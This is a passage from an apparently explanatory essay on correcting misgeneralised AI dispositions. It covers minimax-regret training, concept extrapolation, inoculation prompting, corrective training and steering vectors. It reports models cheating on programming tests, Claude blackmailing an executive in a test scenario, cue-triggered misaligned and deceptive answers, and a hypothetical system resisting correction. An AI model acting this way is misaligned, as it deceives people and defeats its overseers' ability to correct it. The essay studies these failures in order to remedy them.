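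It is unclear whether the first method works for states that arise naturally. Schachter suggests testing whether a model in a blackmail scenario can report that it is desperate. Schachter also cites earlier work in which models' answers reflected social stereotypes that their reasoning did not mention. Training can also distort the reports. Current models often deny having any feelings, and one that has been discussing its emotions with an interested user may claim more of them to suit the user.

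A report is more useful if it includes a prediction the examiner can check. Before testing the four combinations of cue and outcome, the examiner could ask the assistant, in a separate conversation, how often it would cheat in each. If it says it cheats only to pass, but still cheats when the result doesn't count, its explanation is wrong. If its predictions are accurate, it may have some insight into its motives, or it may just be good at predicting how models like it behave. To tell which, the examiner could give the same description to a similar model without the extra training and see whether that model predicts the assistant's behaviour just as well.

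## Correcting a misgeneralised disposition

Once an examiner knows how a system misbehaves, its developers have to change the disposition that causes it to do so. They can vary the training situations, train more on the situations where the system does worst, ask people which of several possible goals they meant, train the finished system further, or alter its internal states. Researchers have tried all five, mostly in toy games and small experiments, and usually without knowing whether they were correcting a goal or an urge.

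### More varied training

If some CoinRun training levels put the coin away from the end, an agent that runs past the coin misses the reward, and the updates weaken whatever caused that behaviour. This can work whether the agent has a goal or an urge, because updates change the parameters that produce the behaviour.

It is hard to know how much variety is enough. Moving the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found that some tasks need more. In its experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese in a small maze. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, ordinary training kept producing agents that headed for the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to stop agents from heading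 for the dish.

Variety in training also helps only with the features that designers think to vary. An agent that trained with coins in every position could still have learned to approach anything round and yellow. It is probably best to include the variety from the start, because agents can keep favouring features of the first thing they trained on.

If designers can't create the situations that would reveal the misgeneralisation before release, the agent could ask an expert for help whenever it meets something unfamiliar, an approach Trinh and colleagues studied in 2024. But the agent may not recognise a displaced coin as unfamiliar, since the coin, the walls and the monsters all appeared in training.

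### Minimising the worst regret

Levels that expose a proxy may be so rare that they hardly affect ordinary training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes to train against regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best that any policy could do in the same level:

G(π, L) = max_π′ V(π′, L) − V(π, L)

Here V(π, L) is the expected return of policy π in level L, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training optimises a policy for its average return across the training levels, whereas minimax regret training optimises it to make its largest regret in any level as small as possible.

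Suppose 995 of every 1,000 training levels have the coin at the end and the other five have it somewhere else. Getting the coin is worth 1, and missing it is worth 0.

| Policy | Return with coin at the end | Return with coin elsewhere | Average return in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Fetches the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Real training rarely finds the best policy. If it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it could produce either of these two policies. But if it stops within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret, which is 0, the policy must get at least 0.99 in both kinds of level. If the coin were away from the end in 90% of levels after release, the policy that goes to the end would average only 0.1, while any policy that met the regret standard would still average at least 0.99.

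Maximising the lowest return instead fails if some levels are impossible. When a wall blocks off the coin, every policy gets a return of 0 there, so the lowest return is the same for good and bad policies. Every policy also has a regret of 0 in that level, because none could have done better, so the level doesn't affect a comparison based on regret.

The paper proves more generally that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the smallest possible will also have a return within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of the levels it meets. The proof assumes the policy has full information about the level, and the bound needs a correction when it doesn't. The guarantee concerns return and not motivation, so an agent with many well-placed urges could meet it as well as an agent with the intended goal. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations outside the set of levels considered.

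In practice, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent seems to have high regret and trains it further on them. The researchers tested two kinds of adversary. One stores high-regret levels that come up in ordinary sampling, and the other also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, both kinds prevented the failure when only 1% of the levels sampled exposed the proxy. When the researchers gave the editing adversary the exact best return for each level, it was highly effective in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 exposed the proxy.

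Without that information, the adversary has to use the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level as its estimate of the best possible return. In a maze of keys and chests, most training levels had three keys and ten chests, while the levels that exposed the proxy of collecting keys had ten keys and three chests. Agents rarely got a high return by chance with so few chests, so the adversary underestimated the best possible return and did not favour these levels. The editing adversary then did worse than ordinary training. Both adversaries also performed poorly when levels that exposed the proxy were extremely rare. If there were none, only edits that could create them helped.

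A powerful adversary could do harm if the reward is sometimes wrong. If an agent does what its designers intended in a level where a flawed reward is higher for something else, its regret there is high, so the adversary would keep choosing that level until the agent learned to exploit the flaw. The paper assumes that the reward is reliable in the levels that expose the proxy, and leaves uncertain rewards to future work.

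### Asking people which goal they meant

Another approach is to identify which goals are consistent with the training data and let a person choose between them. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, claimed to have solved CoinRun this way. They called the method concept extrapolation because it extends concepts learned in training to new environments.

The agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with displaced coins, without reward, and recorded images of its first 50 steps in each. An algorithm compared these images with the ones from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at one high-scoring image for each function and pick the function whose image showed what the designers wanted. The agent then trained for another 100,000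 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

After retraining, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that pursued the average of the two functions, without a human choosing between them, got it in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues also show a level where the retrained agent turned back for a coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall.

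This is good evidence that the method changed the agent's disposition, but "solved" is too strong. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the paper doesn't say how often this was because it died or got stuck. The algorithm was proprietary, which made the result hard for others to check. The paper's claim that the method uses no new reward information is strictly true only of the version without the human choice.

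The method works only if the intended goal is among the candidates and people can recognise it. People can easily tell a coin from a wall in a picture, but it would be much harder to find an example that showed whether a language model had learned to be honest or only to seem honest.

### Further training and the cues it misses

Developers often discover a problem late and then train the system on examples of good behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this repair and two others on language models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Most of these models are not strict cases of goal misgeneralisation, but developers could use the same repairs on models that are.

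Another repair mixes the bad data with good data. The last, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad examples so that a well-behaved assistant could plausibly have given the same answers. The researchers questioned the repaired models with and without cues. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. For the inoculated model in the table, it was the inoculation prompt.

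| Repair | What they measured | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% helpful conversation | Misaligned answers from GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 helpful examples after the insecure code | Misaligned answers from GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Inoculation during training on Hitler's biographical facts | GPT-4.1 giving its name as Hitler | Almost never | Nearly 100% |

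The cues could be as ordinary as a mention of fishing. After GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none to someone bored on a road trip.

Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation, it did so far more often when it was given the inoculation prompt again. That prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and even an instruction never to do so could make it call itself Hitler. These results varied a lot between training runs. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very close to it brought the behaviour back.

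Training on good examples afterwards came closest to fully correcting the disposition. Even with the cue, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, though that rate could still matter in a widely used product.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that narrow training makes the model worse in general and, in addition, worse when certain cues are present. The repairs reduce the general tendency but may not remove the response to the cues. The figures for GPT-4o fit this idea. Before any repair, prompts that resembled the coding context raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%, which multiplies the odds by about seven. After the 10,000 helpful examples, the cue still raised the rate about tenfold. Both rates had fallen greatly, but the cue's relative effect was about as strong as before. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different experiments and 0.41% amounts to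 about ten answers at most.

When the cue was present, these models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived people on subjects unrelated to their training. A cue can also trigger an urge, but an urge favours one type of action. Here the cue seems to switch on a whole character, as the persona account predicts. A hidden goal of doing harm explains this behaviour less well, because answering as a Python string gives a model no better opportunity to harm anyone.

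The experiments mostly used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Inoculation may work better when a model trains on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. In one test, GPT-4.1 trained with an inoculation prompt on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. The prompt later triggered misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if the model had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1.

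Training on good examples can also miss whole kinds of task. Dubiński and colleagues describe the Anthropic experiments in which a model learned to cheat at programming. Further safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misbehaviour from chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

A developer who knows the cue could include it in the corrective examples, so that training directly changes the model's response to it. This seems the natural remedy, though these experiments did not test it. A developer who doesn't know the cue would have to search for it, and the inoculation results suggest that it could be almost any text that shares a few words with the original prompt.

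### Changing internal states

Developers can also change a model's activity directly. Evans told Qureshi about persona vectors, which work like dials for traits such as maliciousness. Researchers find them by comparing a model's activity on examples with and without the trait. Anthropic's emotion vectors are similar, and steering Claude towards "calm" stopped it from blackmailing anyone in the test scenario. Evans adds that such a dial gives some control over behaviour but doesn't explain everything the model understands by a complex idea like evil.

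Steering takes effect at once and doesn't require anyone to know the cue. But it lasts only while someone applies it, and it can have side effects. Steering with "calm", for example, made the model more willing to go along with doubtful claims. Dubiński and colleagues also describe how Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training, including steering with a vector for an evil persona. The most effective method was to mix in ordinary examples that an aligned model would be likely to produce and a misaligned one would not. Since this is a form of data mixing, it may have left some conditional misalignment.

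Editing what a system values would be a more permanent change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) discusses this for a future system that plans its actions and has a critic that evaluates the plans. Engineers would find a concept such as human flourishing inside the system and edit the critic so that the system strongly desired it. They would then limit further learning so that no other desire could become as strong. Byrnes proposed a plan of this kind in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it.

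The edit would work only if the critic guided the system's choices. The CoinRun actor ran past the place its critic valued most, so making the critic value coins highly would not have changed where the trained agent went. The edit would have mattered only if training had continued and the edited critic had influenced the actor's updates.

### Which remedy suits which account

Any match between these remedies and the philosophers' and psychologists' accounts of anger and fear is an inference, because those writers were not proposing ways to fix AI systems.

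| Account | What to change | Closest remedy | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moors | The outcome that the system values, or what it expects from its actions | Choosing the right reward function and retraining | The CoinRun agent fetched more coins, but perhaps without valuing an outcome |
| Wiegman | The response to the cue | Corrective training that includes the cue | Repairs that left out the cue also left some of the response to it |
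| Scarantino | The control that can block an impulse | Training the system to check an action before taking it | Little direct evidence |
| Yip | The state that strengthens certain desires | Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" | Steering changed the behaviour, but perhaps not by changing desires |

On Frijda's account, correcting a misgeneralised disposition would mean changing how the system appraises the situation. Inoculation prompting is a little like this, because it gives bad behaviour a harmless interpretation. Results with it suggest that a new interpretation may apply only when something in the context recalls it, and the reminder can itself become a cue for the old behaviour.

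Repeated exposure to a cue may not be enough to retrain the response to it. Byrnes describes how a fear of spiders can sustain itself. The thought of a spider causes strong arousal, and the brain treats that arousal as confirmation that it was warranted. Thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may change nothing, while carefully designed exposure therapy can help. An AI system whose reward comes from outside should not have this problem, but it could arise in a system that learns partly from its own reactions, for example by scoring its own answers.

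Strengthening control is the least tested of the four remedies. Scarantino holds that the stronger an emotion is, the less control people have over it, so a learned check might fail when the system most needs it. Even if the check worked, it would leave the motive in place, so the system might find another route to its goal or direct an urge at another target.

The effect of a remedy can also help identify the motive. In the earlier example of a programming assistant, three motives all led it to cheat 60% of the time after a run of failures, as long as the result counted. Suppose the developers use steering to remove the state that the failures produce. If the assistant simply has the goal of passing, it should still cheat 60% of the time. If the state is an urge, cheating should fall to 5%. If the state strengthens a goal, cheating should fall to 20%, the rate without any failures, and the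 developers would still have to deal with the goal.

### Too little correction or too much

Byrnes argues that correcting a system's desires too little or too much is risky. He is discussing future systems in which one learning process learns how the world works and another adjusts desires to fit the reward. If the second process does too little, the system may keep desires that only roughly match the reward, which is how he describes goal misgeneralisation. If it does too much, the system's desires will fit the reward function so closely that they also fit its errors. For example, a system rewarded for human approval might learn to threaten people until they approve.

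One compromise is to stop adjusting a system's desires partway through training, which works only if the system learns the intended desire before the harmful one. Byrnes doubts that it would. A system may learn to avoid getting caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, because people get annoyed only when they notice.

Byrnes thinks selective updating is more promising, and suggests that human compassion partly works this way. On his theory, people learn what others feel mainly when those others are present, and the learning pauses when they are absent, so we don't gradually learn to stop caring about distant people just because harming them has no bad consequences for us. This is a hypothesis about the brain. One commenter on the essay replied that the risk of getting caught explains more of people's good behaviour than Byrnes allows.

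Stopping early also leaves the system with whatever desires it has at that point, which may depend on the order of its training. Byrnes worries more that the concepts behind those desires may change. A system that wants human flourishing will have to decide what counts as flourishing in situations nobody has met before, and it may lack the reactions people would use to judge them. Another commenter objected that language models already reason quite well about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes agreed that current models are basically fine, mostly, he thinks, because they imitate human writing, but he expects reinforcement learning to matter more in future systems.

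The choice is easier when the reward is correct. The CoinRun reward had no errors to exploit, so its designers could safely have continued training with coins in new places. Overcorrection is a real danger for the programming assistant, because more training on tests it can cheat would make the cheating worse. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that both problems can occur at once, so there may be no safe middle amount of training.

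A capable system might also resist correction by avoiding experiences that it foresaw would change its desires. Byrnes compares this to a person avoiding cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. Like deceptive alignment, this requires a long-term goal and some understanding of training. An urge alone would not lead a system to do this, which is a reason to expect urges to be easier to correct once developers have found the cue.

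### Grounding alignment in affect

In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability* (May 2025), Sennesh and Ramstead argue that we can't work out what people value from their behaviour alone, because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as values. They propose that an aligned system must represent people's affective states, especially valence, and the bodily conditions behind them. This information might narrow down what people want.

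Their hypothesis is that valence evolved from taxis, the way simple animals steer towards some things and away from others. They model the signal that guides this steering as

r = ‖∇ log γ(z)‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

where γ(z) is the concentration of something attractive at position z, v is the animal's velocity, and θ is the angle between its direction of movement and the direction in which the logarithm of the concentration rises fastest. The signal is positive when the animal is moving towards more of what attracts it and negative when it is moving away. In animals like us, on this hypothesis, the same mechanism also came to steer the body's internal condition.

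Sennesh and Ramstead apply the model to the worm *C. elegans*. They chose it because it doesn't learn to associate cues over time, so its movements reflect what attracts it now rather than what it expects later. They acknowledge that a model of human affect would need to include such learning, as well as our ability to interpret situations and understand other minds. The proposal is still far from a usable remedy, since they report no experiment on an AI system.

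Byrnes raises an objection that would apply if developers used a model of human affect as a reward. A system rewarded for signs of happiness could score higher by forcing people to show those signs, or by altering people to show them more easily. Sennesh and Ramstead could answer that they want systems to represent feelings, not to maximise signs of them. But representing feelings doesn't make a system care about them. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude understood what the executive feared and used that fear to threaten him.

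A better account of what people value would mainly help developers choose the right reward. But even a system trained on a perfect measure of human feeling could learn a proxy for it, such as smiling faces or cheerful replies. Developers would still need to train it in situations where people smile without being happy.
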